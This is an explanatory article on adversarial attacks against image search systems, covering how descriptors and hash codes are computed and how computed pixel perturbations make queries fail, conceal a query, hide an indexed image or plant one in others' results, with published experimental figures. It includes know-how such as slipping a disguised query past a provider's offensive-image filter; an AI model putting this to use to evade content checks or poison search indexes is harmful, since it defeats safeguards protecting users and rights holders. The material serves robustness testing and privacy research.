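# Adversarial attacks on image retrieval systems: unfindable images, concealed queries and how to test for them

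## How image search works and how an image can be altered to mislead it

An image retrieval system takes a picture as its query and returns similar pictures from a stored collection. Shoppers use these systems to find items they can recognise but not describe, such as a lamp. *From Pixels to Purchase* (2026) reports that the home-goods retailer Wayfair accepts a photograph in its main search bar. Mercari, a Japanese second-hand marketplace with more than 20 million monthly users, uses image retrieval to fill the "Visually Similar Items" section of its product pages. Robots use it to work out where they are, by matching the camera's view against photographs with known locations.

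An adversarial attack on an image search system is a small, computed change to a picture's pixels that alters what the system finds. The original and altered pictures may look identical to a person, yet searching with each may return no results in common.

### From a picture to a ranked list

The query image is the picture a user submits, and the index is the collection the system searches. Papers also call the index a database, gallery or background collection. A neural network computes a descriptor for each image, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures of similar things. The system compares descriptors rather than pixels because two photographs of the same church from opposite sides of the street have hardly any matching pixels.

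*Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019) describes the steps for convolutional networks, which pass small pattern detectors across the whole picture.

1. The system resizes the photograph so that its longer side has a fixed length.
2. The network turns the resized picture into a coarse grid. Each position in the grid holds several hundred or more numbers, and each number measures how strongly one learned pattern shows up there.
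3. Pooling collapses the grid into a single list. For each pattern the system keeps the largest value found anywhere in the picture, or the sum, or a mean weighted towards the large values.
4. Normalisation divides the list by its own length, so that every descriptor has length 1.
5. Many systems then apply whitening, a fixed transformation that centres the descriptors and evens out numbers that tend to rise and fall together, and normalise once more.

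The system runs every indexed image through these steps in advance. When a query arrives, it computes one new descriptor, compares it with the stored ones and lists the indexed images from nearest to farthest.

Newer systems replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them together, but the surrounding steps have changed little. *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?* (2026) describes a typical system, which resizes the picture to 224 × 224 pixels, computes a descriptor with CLIP (a network trained on images paired with their captions), normalises it, and searches with FAISS, a software library for fast approximate matching. A commercial system adds stages after the search. *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (Yada, Akiyama and colleagues, 2025) describes Mercari's system,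 which searches tens of millions of items using descriptors of 128 numbers, then drops candidates whose price is far from that of the item on view and reorders the rest by category. An altered image that reaches the candidate list can still be removed at this stage.

### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two descriptors. For descriptors of length 1, it equals the inner product, which comes from multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results.

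Suppose descriptors had only two numbers. A query with raw output (3, 4) has length 5, so normalisation gives (0.6, 0.8). The index holds three images:

- A, at (0.8, 0.6), has similarity 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.
- B, at (1, 0), has similarity 0.6.
- C, at (−0.8, 0.6), has similarity −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

The system returns A, then B, then C. Ranking by straight-line distance gives the same order (Govindappa, 2026, *Visual Product Search Benchmark*), because for descriptors of length 1 the squared distance is 2 minus twice the similarity.

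### Hash codes and the retrieval threshold

Long lists of decimal numbers take up storage and slow down the search. Some systems therefore reduce each descriptor to a hash code, a short string of bits. Xiao, Wang and Gao, in *Evade Deep Image Retrieval by Stashing Private Images in the Hash Space*, give a typical length of 16 to 128 bits. The last layer of the network outputs one number per bit, and the system keeps only each number's sign, +1 or −1.

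The distance between two hash codes is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. For two codes h and h′ of m bits it is

D(h, h′) = ½ (m − h · h′),

where h · h′ is the inner product. Each position where the codes agree adds 1 to the inner product and each position where they differ subtracts 1, so the formula counts the disagreements. Take two codes of 8 bits:

h = (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1)
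h′ = (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1)

They agree in six positions and differ in two, the second and the sixth. The inner product is 6 − 2 = 4, and the distance is ½ (8 − 4) = 2.

A retrieval threshold is the largest distance at which the system still returns an indexed image. With a threshold of 2, the image with code h′ appears in the results for h, but flipping one more of its matching bits would remove it. Raising the threshold returns more of the relevant images but also lets in unrelated ones. In experiments with 48-bit codes, Xiao and colleagues used thresholds between 8 and 16. Other systems return the nearest K images, whatever their distance.

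### Scoring the results

Two scores are common in this field. Recall@K is the share of queries with at least one relevant image among the first K results. Mean average precision (mAP) reflects how high all the relevant images rank. For each relevant image, precision is the fraction of results down to and including its rank that are relevant. The average of these fractions over all the relevant images in the index is the query's average precision, and mAP is the mean of this value over all queries.

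Suppose the index holds exactly two images relevant to a query, and an attacker alters that query.

| Rank | Original query | Altered query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | relevant | irrelevant |
| 2 | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| 3 | relevant | irrelevant |
| 4 | irrelevant | relevant |
| 5 | irrelevant | relevant |

The original query has an average precision of (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83, and the altered query has (1/4 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.325. Recall@1 falls from 1 to 0 but Recall@5 stays at 1, so the same attack looks like a complete success on Recall@1 and a complete failure on Recall@5. Choosing the score is therefore part of any robustness test. Papers usually print both scores as percentages.

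### Why a small change can move a descriptor far

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation of how small pixel changes can add up to a large effect. If we simplify by treating one number in the descriptor as a weighted sum of the pixel values, an attacker who may change each value by at most ε can increase the sum by raising values with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε. The sum then grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of pixel values.

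A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. If the weights have size 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single brightness level in an ordinary image file, the sum moves by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of n and is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller.

Retrieval experiments also show a gap between the effects of random noise and computed changes. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2019) searched a collection of 5,063 images built around Oxford landmarks. Unaltered queries scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 74.42. Random noise lowered the score to 71.45, while the computed change, which degraded the queries about as much, lowered it to 2.31.

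The linear account is incomplete at best, because real networks are not weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave strongly non-linearly even close to an image, and more so in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Features that share neurons interfere with each other, so an attacker can disturb one by slightly changing many unrelated ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents this as at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) combines the two explanations, with linearity letting an attacker follow the gradient and interference determining which directions are sensitive.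 As of August 2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still described the origin of adversarial examples as an open question, but the attacks work whichever account is right.

### Computing the change

The attacker first fixes a perturbation budget, usually a limit ε on how far any pixel value may move. With a budget of 8/255, a common choice in tests on classifiers, no colour value changes by more than 8 of its 255 steps. The attacker also needs a score that says how well the attack is going, such as the distance between the altered image's descriptor and the original one. The rest is a loop:

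1. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. It shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the score.
2. Move every value a small step in the direction that increases the score.
3. Clip: pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original, or that has left the valid range of brightness.
4. Repeat.

Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of full size ε, the fast gradient sign method. The repeated version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They write one round as

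xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L) ),

where xₜ is the image after t rounds, α the step size, L the score and Π the clipping.

Retrieval adds two practical difficulties. If the score is the distance from the original descriptor, the loop cannot start from the untouched image, because the distance and its gradient are both zero there. Liu and colleagues start from a random perturbation instead. If the system uses hash codes, the sign function that produces them is flat almost everywhere and gives no gradient. The attack therefore replaces it during the computation with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve.

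The loop takes little computation and severely degrades retrieval on an undefended model. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, by lowering the cosine similarity between the clean and altered descriptors. They allowed a budget of 3/255 and took 50 steps, each about a quarter of one brightness level. On the easy queries of a standard landmark benchmark, mAP fell from 84.46 to 0.46.

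That attack is untargeted, meaning that it moves an image away from its true matches, no matter where the image ends up. A targeted attack moves the image towards the descriptor of a chosen image or class. In the two-number example, any descriptor far from (0.6, 0.8) is good enough for an untargeted attack, while a targeted one might aim for (1, 0), so that a picture that still looks like the original returns B first. Both attacks use the same loop and differ only in the score. Tolias and colleagues define both scores and replace the fixed budget with a penalty that grows with the visible change.

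An attacker needs full knowledge of the model to compute the gradient, which is called the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks that knowledge and may have to compute the change to the image on their own surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target model.

### No classes, only distances

Most research on adversarial images concerns classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An attack succeeds when it moves the image across the boundary between one class and another. Image search has no fixed classes. According to Govindappa, who works for the visual search company nyris, product search avoids them because a catalogue can hold millions of products, often with few pictures each, and changes constantly. A classifier would need frequent retraining, while a retrieval system only needs a descriptor for each new product.

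An attacker on retrieval therefore has no boundary to aim for. Liu and colleagues instead pushed the descriptor away from its starting point, which requires no labels and no knowledge of what the index contains.

Whether an attack moves a query far enough to change the top result depends on what else is in the index. Suppose an attack moves the example query from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.96, 0.28). Its similarity to A, the true match, is still 0.94, but its similarity to B is now 0.96, so B ranks first. Without B in the index, A would rank first again, even though the altered picture is the same. A success rate measured on a small index may therefore understate how often the same attack would succeed on a large, crowded one.

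An attacker who does know the index can target the ranking directly. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) alter the query to increase its distance to the nearest true match minus its distance to the nearest wrong image, until the wrong image is closer. They count the attack as a success only when the actual ranking over the full index puts a wrong image first.

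### The encoders in use in 2025 and 2026

Many of the founding attacks date from 2019 and 2020 and targeted convolutional networks such as ResNet. The leading encoders are now vision-language models such as CLIP, Google's SigLIP and its multilingual successor, introduced in *SigLIP 2* (2025). In *ILIAS*, Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested dozens of encoders on finding 1,000 particular objects among 100 million other photographs. A ResNet-50 reached an mAP of 1.8% and SigLIP 2 reached 31.3%, each with one extra layer fitted for the task. DINOv2, which learns from images alone, reached 15.3%. Companies have also switched to the newer models. Mercari, for example, replaced a small convolutional network with a version of SigLIP fine-tuned on its own listings, and clicks on the recommended items rose by 50%. Govindappa's benchmark adds Meta's Perception Encoder and DINOv3 and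 Google's Gemini Embedding 2, with descriptors of 1,024 to 3,072 numbers.

Image search has improved, but it has not become resistant to attack. Besides the collapse of DINOv2 at a budget of 3/255, Kira and colleagues found that two place-recognition models built on it keep a Recall@1 of at most 0.2% at 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. The evidence that vision-language encoders are vulnerable is less direct. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* that CLIP descriptors shift measurably even under perturbations made against other networks, but they did not measure search results. Belousov and colleagues attacked the SigLIP encoder inside PaliGemma, a model that describes pictures in words. The standard gradient attack roughly halved the quality score of its captions, from 24.85 to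 12.24, a milder loss than DINOv2's in retrieval.

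## Deciding which attacks to test for

An image search system can fail in several ways, and an assessor who tests for one learns little about the others. The assessor therefore starts with a threat model, a short statement of who alters which image, what that person knows about the system, and whom the change harms. For a second-hand marketplace, it might read: "A seller who knows only that we use a fine-tuned version of a public encoder alters the photograph on their own listing so that it appears beside a rival's lamp. The rival loses sales, and shoppers see a worse match."

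The attacks fall into four cases, depending on whether the attacker alters the query or an indexed image and whether the aim is to avoid a match or force one.

| | Avoid a match | Force a match |
|---|---|---|
| **Altered query** | Failed query: the search no longer finds the picture's true matches | Concealed query: a harmless-looking picture returns the results of a hidden one |
| **Altered indexed image** | Unfindable private image: searches that should return the picture miss it | Planted image: other people's searches return a picture that does not belong there |

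An untargeted attack is enough for the left-hand column, but the right-hand column requires a targeted one. The person who alters a query might not be the one who submits it. For example, someone may alter a holiday photograph before posting it so that a stranger who searches with a copy finds nothing.

The attacker's knowledge is harder to specify. Xiao and Wang point out in *You See What I Want You to See* that commercial providers do not publish their models. An attacker can probe a hidden model by submitting queries and observing the results, but this typically takes several thousand queries per adversarial image, and a provider can limit or charge for queries. Xiao and Wang therefore assume an attacker who uses a surrogate model to compute many images with little compute and waits for some of them to work. That assumption understates the threat to a system built on an unmodified public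 encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2, because anyone can download the same network and compute exact gradients.

### Query symmetry

The distance between two images is the same whichever of them is the query. Xiao and Wang call this query symmetry. If searching with an altered image x′ returns an image t, then searching with t returns x′, provided x′ is in the index. The same computation can therefore produce a concealed query or a planted image. It can also produce a failed query or an unfindable image, since two images pushed beyond the retrieval threshold from each other no longer retrieve each other.

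Suppose a system uses hash codes with a threshold of 5, as in Xiao and Wang's first experiments, and an attacker has brought x′ to a Hamming distance of 4 from t. Each image now retrieves the other. But shoppers search with their own photographs of similar things, whose codes differ from t's by a few bits. Each differing bit can add 1 to the distance from x′, so the attacker can be sure of reaching only queries that differ from t in at most one bit. A planted image's distance from t should therefore be well below the threshold.

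Someone hiding a private photograph needs a margin in the other direction. If the altered version is 12 bits from the original, any query within 6 bits of the original is at least 6 bits from the altered version and does not return it. If the altered version is only 6 bits from the original, a search with the original would not return it, but a search with a slightly different query might.

The symmetry holds for a fixed threshold but can fail in systems that return the nearest K images. Suppose K is 3 and x′ is again 4 bits from t. The index also holds three ordinary images, each differing from t in one bit where x′ and t agree, so each is 5 bits from x′. A search with x′ returns t first, but a search with t returns the three ordinary images and not x′. In such a system, a successful concealed query does not show that the same picture would work as a planted image, so the assessor has to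 test both directions.

People who alter their own queries see the results at once and can try again, whereas an altered image in the index has to work against queries its maker has never seen. It also has to keep working if the provider changes its encoder and recomputes every descriptor.

### Altered images as the danger, or search as the danger

Liu and colleagues describe two opposed views of what the threat is. In the first, the threat is altered images. Some classifiers label a picture by looking up similar stored pictures, so an altered query can mislead them too. Small edits can also stop a system from recognising a copied picture, which makes it harder to enforce copyright and expose forgeries. People who hold this view study attacks to defend the search system.

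On the second view, the search system is the danger and altering images is a form of protection. The main example, which Liu and colleagues take from earlier research, is "cybercasing", in which criminals use online search engines to look for people whose posts show that they own valuable things and are away on holiday. Sharing photographs only in private mode does not fully protect people, because a criminal who obtains the photographs through a data breach can build their own search system.

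A burglar could use a victim's photograph in two ways. The burglar could search with it among pictures with known locations to find out where the house is. The photograph is then the query, and protecting the victim means making that query fail. The burglar could also search a stolen collection for valuables such as expensive bicycles. In that case the victim's photograph is in the index, the burglar's query is unaltered, and only an unfindable image helps. Liu and colleagues mostly tested altered queries, and they conclude that real privacy protection would also require altering the indexed images.

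People with different interests can judge the same test result differently. Liu and colleagues made retrieval scores on the Oxford collection collapse. The operator of a landmark search would call that a severe failure, but a homeowner hiding from burglars would call it a success, and a defence that restored the scores would remove the homeowner's protection. A robustness report should therefore say on whose behalf the assessor ran the test.

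A claim that altered images protect privacy also needs stronger evidence than a claim that a system is vulnerable. An attacker on a shopping site can plant a hundred images and profit if three of them work. Someone who posts a protected photograph cannot recall copies of it or test it against a model that a criminal has not yet chosen. Liu and colleagues suggest that even a modest drop in search quality may deter malicious users. That is plausible for a burglar with thousands of photographs to choose from, but much less so for a stalker looking for one particular person.

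### Who gains and who loses

The table below applies the four cases to five common uses. Reverse image search finds pages that contain a given picture or similar ones. Face search looks for other photographs of the face in a given photograph. Platforms that match uploads against a list of prohibited images treat each upload as a query and the list as the index.

| Use | What someone might do | Case | Who gains | Who loses |
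|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse image search | Alter a stolen profile photograph so that a search does not lead to its real owner | Failed query | The impostor | The owner and the people the impostor deceives |
| Reverse image search | Check whether a sensitive photograph is online without uploading it | Concealed query | The photograph's owner | The provider, which cannot see what it is searching for |
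| Shopping search | Alter a product photograph so that it appears in searches for a rival's product | Planted image | The seller or advertiser | Rivals, shoppers and the marketplace |
| Copyright check on uploads | Alter a pirated picture before uploading it | Failed query | The uploader | The rights holder |
| Copyright search of the web | Alter a pirated picture before publishing it | Unfindable image | The publisher | The rights holder |
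| Face search | Alter one's own portraits before posting them | Unfindable image | The person shown | Anyone searching for that person, including investigators with a good reason |
| Face search | Publish a portrait that comes up in searches for someone else | Planted image | A person who wants to mislead the search | Whoever the search misidentifies |
| Prohibited-image matching | Alter a listed picture so that it passes the check | Failed query | The uploader | The people shown in the picture, and the platform |
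| Prohibited-image matching | Alter a harmless picture so that it matches a listed one, and get others to share it | Forced match by a query | The person who set the trap | Those who share the picture, and moderators who handle false alarms |

In both copyright rows, pirates alter their pictures. The rows are separate because in one the platform checks uploads against registered works, and in the other the rights holder searches for copies. An assessor needs to know which case applies before choosing a test.

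The attack in the last row uses the same computation as a concealed query, but the attacker only wants to set off the alarm and doesn't care about the search results. The relevant measure is therefore how often a harmless picture can reach the threshold, not average ranking quality.

Tolias and colleagues intend concealed queries for people who want to know whether anyone else is using their copyrighted or sensitive picture. But concealed queries could also be used to run searches that providers refuse. Google warns users that a Lens search will not work with offensive images, so it must judge the query picture in some way before answering. A harmless-looking carrier image might pass this check, particularly if the check and the search use different models, which could harm, among others, the people the filter was meant to protect.

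Planted images are a threat only where outsiders can get pictures into the index. Xiao and Wang note that large search engines expand their indexes by crawling the web and caching users' queries, so an attacker need only publish a picture, or perhaps just search with it. They warn that competitors could override product results, advertisers could get free exposure, and someone could make searches for political banners return racist or violent pictures. A retailer that photographs its entire catalogue does not need to test for planted images until it starts accepting customers' photographs or listings from other sellers.

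### What search providers keep

How much a user gains from concealing a query depends partly on what the provider does with ordinary queries. In 2019, Tolias and colleagues quoted a statement from a Google help page that the company might store uploaded pictures for seven days, would keep them out of the search history, and would use them during that time only to improve its products. Papers on concealed queries may still repeat this statement, but it no longer describes Google's practice.

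Google later introduced a Visual Search History setting. According to Google's *Manage your Visual Search History in your Web & App Activity*, turning it off stopped Google from saving new search images to the user's account, but Google could still use previously saved images to improve its visual search.

In 2026 Google began to replace its older controls with a setting called Search Services History. According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, the company saves the pictures that signed-in users submit through Lens, its visual search tool, if both this setting and "Save media" are on. It keeps them for as long as the user chooses, which can be indefinitely. It may also use the saved history to train generative AI models. Google disconnects training data from the user's account and keeps it for up to four years, and it says it will ask permission before showing users' media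 to outside reviewers. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* explains that the new setting carries over the user's earlier choice, so it is on for people who had the older Web & App Activity setting on.

Turning the history off stops Google from saving new searches to the account, and from training generative models on them unless the user sends feedback. Google still collects data that it does not associate with an account, may use recent searches temporarily to improve results, and can keep using any past history the user has not deleted. The current policy gives no retention period for pictures submitted while the history is off, so it has no equivalent of the old seven-day limit.

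Until late 2026, users who did not want Google to train on their searches had to give up their search history. Google had announced the training by email over the summer, but many recipients missed it because the subject line did not mention AI (Smalley, 2026, *Google to stop blocking search history*). After widespread criticism, Google announced on November 30 that users would be able to opt out of training and keep their history (Google, 2026, *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*). The option applies only to future activity and will reach users over the coming months (McNeal, 2026, *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training*). Google named only Search, Maps and Shopping, so it is unclear whether the opt-out covers every service affected in the summer (Smalley, 2026). The option limits what Google does with a saved picture but not how long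 the picture stays in the user's history.

Microsoft is less specific about pictures. In *Using Bing Visual Search*, it tells users that it may use their photographs to improve Bing's image processing, but gives no time limit. Its general policy on search history is more detailed, but covers search terms, locations and identifiers without mentioning uploaded images. Under this policy, Microsoft stops using identifiers linked to an account or device for personalisation after 18 months. It also plans to keep signed-in users' search data for up to five years to improve its products, after removing sensitive information. Users can delete their search data at any time.

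TinEye, a reverse image search engine, makes the strongest promise. It says it never saves uploaded images, deletes each one immediately after showing the results, and never adds it to the index. The last commitment also means nobody can plant an image in TinEye just by searching with it. TinEye searches with a "fingerprint" that it computes from the image, and does not say whether it deletes the fingerprint too.

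Outsiders cannot easily check these companies' descriptions of their own practices. If the descriptions are accurate, a concealed query adds little privacy at TinEye, which holds the picture for only a few seconds. A Google user who only wants to keep a picture out of their account can turn off "Save media", which is far easier than computing an adversarial image. A concealed query is more useful to someone who does not want the provider to receive the picture at all.

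## Altered queries that no longer find their matches

An untargeted attack is enough to make a query fail. Liu and colleagues built one of the first for image retrieval, PIRE (Perturbations for Image Retrieval Error). Attacks on current encoders still use almost the same computation.

### How PIRE works

PIRE looks for a perturbation v that solves

maximise ‖f(x) − f(x + v)‖², with no value in v larger than ε in either direction,

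where x is the query image and f is the network that computes the descriptor. The attack is white-box but needs no labels. It follows the loop described in the first section, starting from a random v, with two differences. It updates v with Adam, an optimisation method that adjusts the step size for each value separately. After the last round, the 200th or 500th in the main tests, it multiplies v by 10 before adding it to the image and saving the result.

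The multiplication is there because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, while the attack computes with fractions. If a perturbation changes every value by less than half a level, saving the picture rounds the changes away and the file is identical to the original.

Multiplying by 10 makes the changes visible, because the limit ε applies to v and a value in the finished picture can change by up to 10ε. Liu and colleagues therefore refined the last step to enlarge the perturbation only enough to survive rounding. They measured visible damage with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical pictures. After 200 rounds on Oxford queries, the refinement raised SSIM from 0.757 to 0.801. It hardly changed the strength of the attack, and all the results below come from the refined version.

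### Results on Oxford and Paris landmarks

Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-101 with generalised-mean pooling (GeM), at the time the best retrieval network on their two test collections, Oxford5k (the Oxford landmarks from the first section) and Paris6k (6,412 images). The network's developers had fine-tuned it on 120,000 landmark photographs from other cities. Each collection has 55 standard queries showing 11 buildings or landmarks. A query can be the whole photograph or only the part inside a box around the building.

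| | Oxford5k, whole image | Oxford5k, box | Paris6k, whole image | Paris6k, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP, unaltered | 74.42 | 78.39 | 87.26 | 87.27 |
| mAP, PIRE, 200 rounds | 18.00 | 22.98 | 26.53 | 34.49 |
| mAP, PIRE, 500 rounds | 2.31 | 3.93 | 7.18 | 10.53 |
| SSIM, 200 rounds | 0.754 | 0.801 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| SSIM, 500 rounds | 0.687 | 0.738 | 0.716 | 0.727 |

Fifty-five queries is a small sample, but these drops are far too large to be chance. The image quality is less impressive. Liu and colleagues consider both levels acceptable, but someone who wants to post a holiday photograph may find an SSIM of 0.687 too low. The two most effective older methods in their comparison, which erase or forge the distinctive points that pre-neural search systems relied on, kept SSIM above 0.91.

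### Comparing the attack with random noise

Liu and colleagues ran the random-noise test mentioned in the first section to check whether any picture damaged this much would make a poor query. On Oxford5k, the noisy pictures had an average SSIM of 0.652, slightly worse than PIRE's 0.687, yet the noise lowered mAP by only about 3 points, while PIRE lowered it by 72. The loss therefore comes almost entirely from how PIRE arranges its changes rather than how much it changes the picture.

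Liu and colleagues also tried PIRE on GIST, an older hand-designed descriptor that summarises the layout of a scene, where it did no more harm than the noise control. On Oxford5k, PIRE and noise each lowered the mAP of GIST search from 19.29 to 14.71, and on Paris6k noise left a lower score than PIRE (9.93 against 12.11). GIST is sensitive to noise, so these results don't show that PIRE has an effect of its own on it. PIRE did have such an effect on CEDD, a descriptor of colour and texture, lowering the Oxford5k score from 10.77 to 2.54 while noise left it at 10.68.

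Two other results are harder to interpret because they lack this control. Against SIFT, which matches small patches around distinctive points, PIRE lowered mAP on Oxford5k from 51.59 to 44.05, but noise might have lowered it as much. When the attacker computed the change on a different network, VGG, and then searched with the ResNet, PIRE lowered mAP to 2.91 on Oxford5k and 9.39 on Paris6k. However, these queries had an SSIM about 0.15 lower than those made on the ResNet itself, and the noise experiment does not cover damage that severe.

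The control is still necessary with newer encoders. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, using nine types of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. They found that the models' descriptors were generally not robust even to these edits. A tester who reports that an altered query moved the descriptor should therefore also report how far ordinary noise or compression moves it.

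### Resizing and cropping

PIRE computes its changes for one exact grid of pixels, and ordinary editing disturbs that grid. Liu and colleagues resized and cropped the Oxford box queries after 500 rounds of the attack. Editing also lowers the scores of unattacked queries, so a fair comparison uses attacked and unattacked queries that have had the same edit. The last column gives the share of the score that the attack still removes.

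| Edit | mAP, unaltered | mAP, PIRE | Loss due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.39 | 3.93 | 95% |
| Resized to 50% | 65.09 | 55.91 | 14% |
| Resized to 80% | 74.31 | 41.41 | 44% |
| Resized to 150% | 71.30 | 16.08 | 77% |
| Resized to 200% | 62.03 | 12.06 | 81% |
| Cropped to 90% | 76.01 | 24.13 | 68% |
| Cropped to 80% | 76.01 | 27.26 | 64% |
| Cropped to 60% | 69.54 | 25.81 | 63% |
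| Cropped to 40% | 46.89 | 10.35 | 78% |

Shrinking a picture to half its size nearly defeats the attack, because it blends neighbouring pixels and averages out their opposing changes. Enlarging weakens the attack much less, since it mainly inserts new pixels between the altered ones. Cropping leaves the remaining pixels unchanged, but removing even a tenth of the picture weakens the attack somewhat, because the attacker computed the perturbation for the whole picture. With only 55 queries, the small differences between the first three crops are probably due to chance.

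Halving an image's size is an ordinary edit. Websites shrink uploaded photographs, and most search systems resize the query before processing it. An attack that works on the original file may therefore fail in a real system, unless the attacker knows the final size and computes the change for that size.

### When the index contains altered pictures too

If many people altered their photographs, some of the altered versions would end up in the index. Two photographs of the same building altered by the same attack might then resemble each other again. Liu and colleagues tested this with one query from each collection. They replaced all the relevant images in the index with versions made by 200 rounds of PIRE and measured average precision.

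| Query | Relevant images in the index | Christ Church, Oxford | Arc de Triomphe, Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 93.88 | 89.52 |
| PIRE, 200 rounds | Unaltered | 2.83 | 7.39 |
| PIRE, 200 rounds | PIRE, 200 rounds | 34.52 | 48.85 |
| PIRE, 500 rounds | PIRE, 200 rounds | 22.43 | 36.42 |

When both the query and the indexed pictures are altered, the search recovers only some of the matches, and it does less well when the two went through different numbers of rounds. Liu and colleagues suggest that people use varied settings. The experiment used only two queries, too few to establish how large the effect is. It also did not search the altered index with an unaltered photograph, which is the test that matters for keeping stored pictures private.

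### Aiming for the opposite descriptor

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, push the query's descriptor towards a specific target, its exact opposite, which they call the opposite-direction feature. In the two-number example from the first section, the query at (0.6, 0.8) would move towards (−0.6, −0.8). If it got there, its similarity to the true match A would fall from 0.96 to −0.96, and the ranking A, B, C would become C, B, A.

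This sounds like a different attack from PIRE, but for descriptors of length 1 it is the same one. If u is the original descriptor, u′ the altered one and θ the angle between them, then

‖u′ + u‖² = 2 + 2 cos θ and ‖u′ − u‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

Zheng and colleagues minimise the first expression and PIRE maximises the second. The two add up to 4, so any change that lowers the first raises the second by the same amount. In the ResNet-50 that Zheng and colleagues attacked, the pooled values are never negative, so two descriptors can be at most at right angles. The attack can therefore move a descriptor towards its opposite but can't reach it.

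Their more lasting contribution is a comparison with attacks borrowed from image classification. Many retrieval networks are trained to sort pictures into classes, and an attacker can lower the score of the most likely class or raise the score of the least likely one. But the query usually belongs to none of these classes. Zheng and colleagues tested this on Market-1501, a collection of pedestrians filmed by six cameras on a university campus. The network was trained on 751 people and tested on 750 others. The table gives Recall@1, with the budget in brightness levels out of 255.

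| Budget | Best of three class-based attacks | Opposite-direction attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.56 | 88.56 |
| 2 | 81.06 | 82.54 |
| 4 | 61.19 | 53.59 |
| 8 | 28.12 | 11.02 |
| 12 | 11.73 | 2.64 |
| 16 | 4.87 | 0.68 |

The gap is wider when the first ten results are counted. At a budget of 16, the best class-based attack still left a true match among them for 14.31% of queries, against 2.88% for the opposite-direction attack. On photographs of bird species the network had not seen in training, the opposite-direction attack cut Recall@1 from 44.53 to 1.81, while the best class-based attack cut it to 8.74. On CIFAR-10, a classification test with fixed classes, attacking the descriptor had no clear advantage, which supports the explanation.

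Small budgets look safer in this table than they are, because Zheng and colleagues gave the attack fewer rounds at smaller budgets. It had two or three rounds at a budget of 2 and twenty at a budget of 16. Recent tests use 50 or 100 rounds at every budget.

A more accurate pedestrian model kept a Recall@1 of 34.00 at a budget of 16, down from 92.70. This is also uncertain evidence that more accurate models resist attacks better, because the repeated attacks were probably getting stuck. On that model, a class-based attack with many small steps left Recall@1 at 73.04, while the one-step version lowered it to 37.11. Taking more steps should not make an attack so much weaker. A better-tuned repeated attack might well have lowered Recall@1 further.

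### One perturbation for every picture

PIRE and the opposite-direction attack both compute a new perturbation for each picture. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) instead computes a single perturbation that an attacker can add to any query. An attacker who already has the perturbation needs neither the model nor much computing power.

A universal perturbation cannot exploit the details of one picture, so it has to disturb the relations between pictures in general. Li and colleagues first group a set of landmark photographs into clusters of similar images. They then compare two scores. The pair-wise score takes, for each training picture, one image from its own cluster and one from the farthest cluster, and adds up

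max(0, α + d(far, altered) − d(near, altered)),

where d is the distance between descriptors and α is a safety margin. Minimising this sum makes the altered picture land closer to the unrelated image than to the related one. The list-wise score considers the order of a longer sample of results, treats the reversed order as ideal, and gives the most weight to changes near the top.

They trained the perturbation on 1,691 pictures and tested it on others. On a ResNet-101 with GeM pooling, the list-wise version lowered mAP from 86.24 to 31.73 on Oxford5k and from 90.66 to 32.07 on Paris6k. The pair-wise version was almost as strong, at 34.81 and 33.76. A version aimed at class labels lowered mAP only to 68.45 and 79.00, a weakness Zheng and colleagues also found. Over six networks, the list-wise perturbation removed between 48% and 68% of the retrieval score on average. This is a serious loss,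 but it leaves far more of the search working than PIRE does.

Image size affects this attack too. Li and colleagues resize each training picture at random, to between 256 and 1,024 pixels, and stretch the perturbation to match. On a VGG network this removed 64% of the score. Training at a fixed 362 pixels, the size at which the network's developers had trained it, removed only 26%. The perturbation also works mostly on the type of network used to produce it. It removed 35% to 68% of the score when only the pooling method changed, but 8% to 24% when the network itself changed. A later section covers how an attacker might overcome this by querying a public search engine.

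### Current encoders

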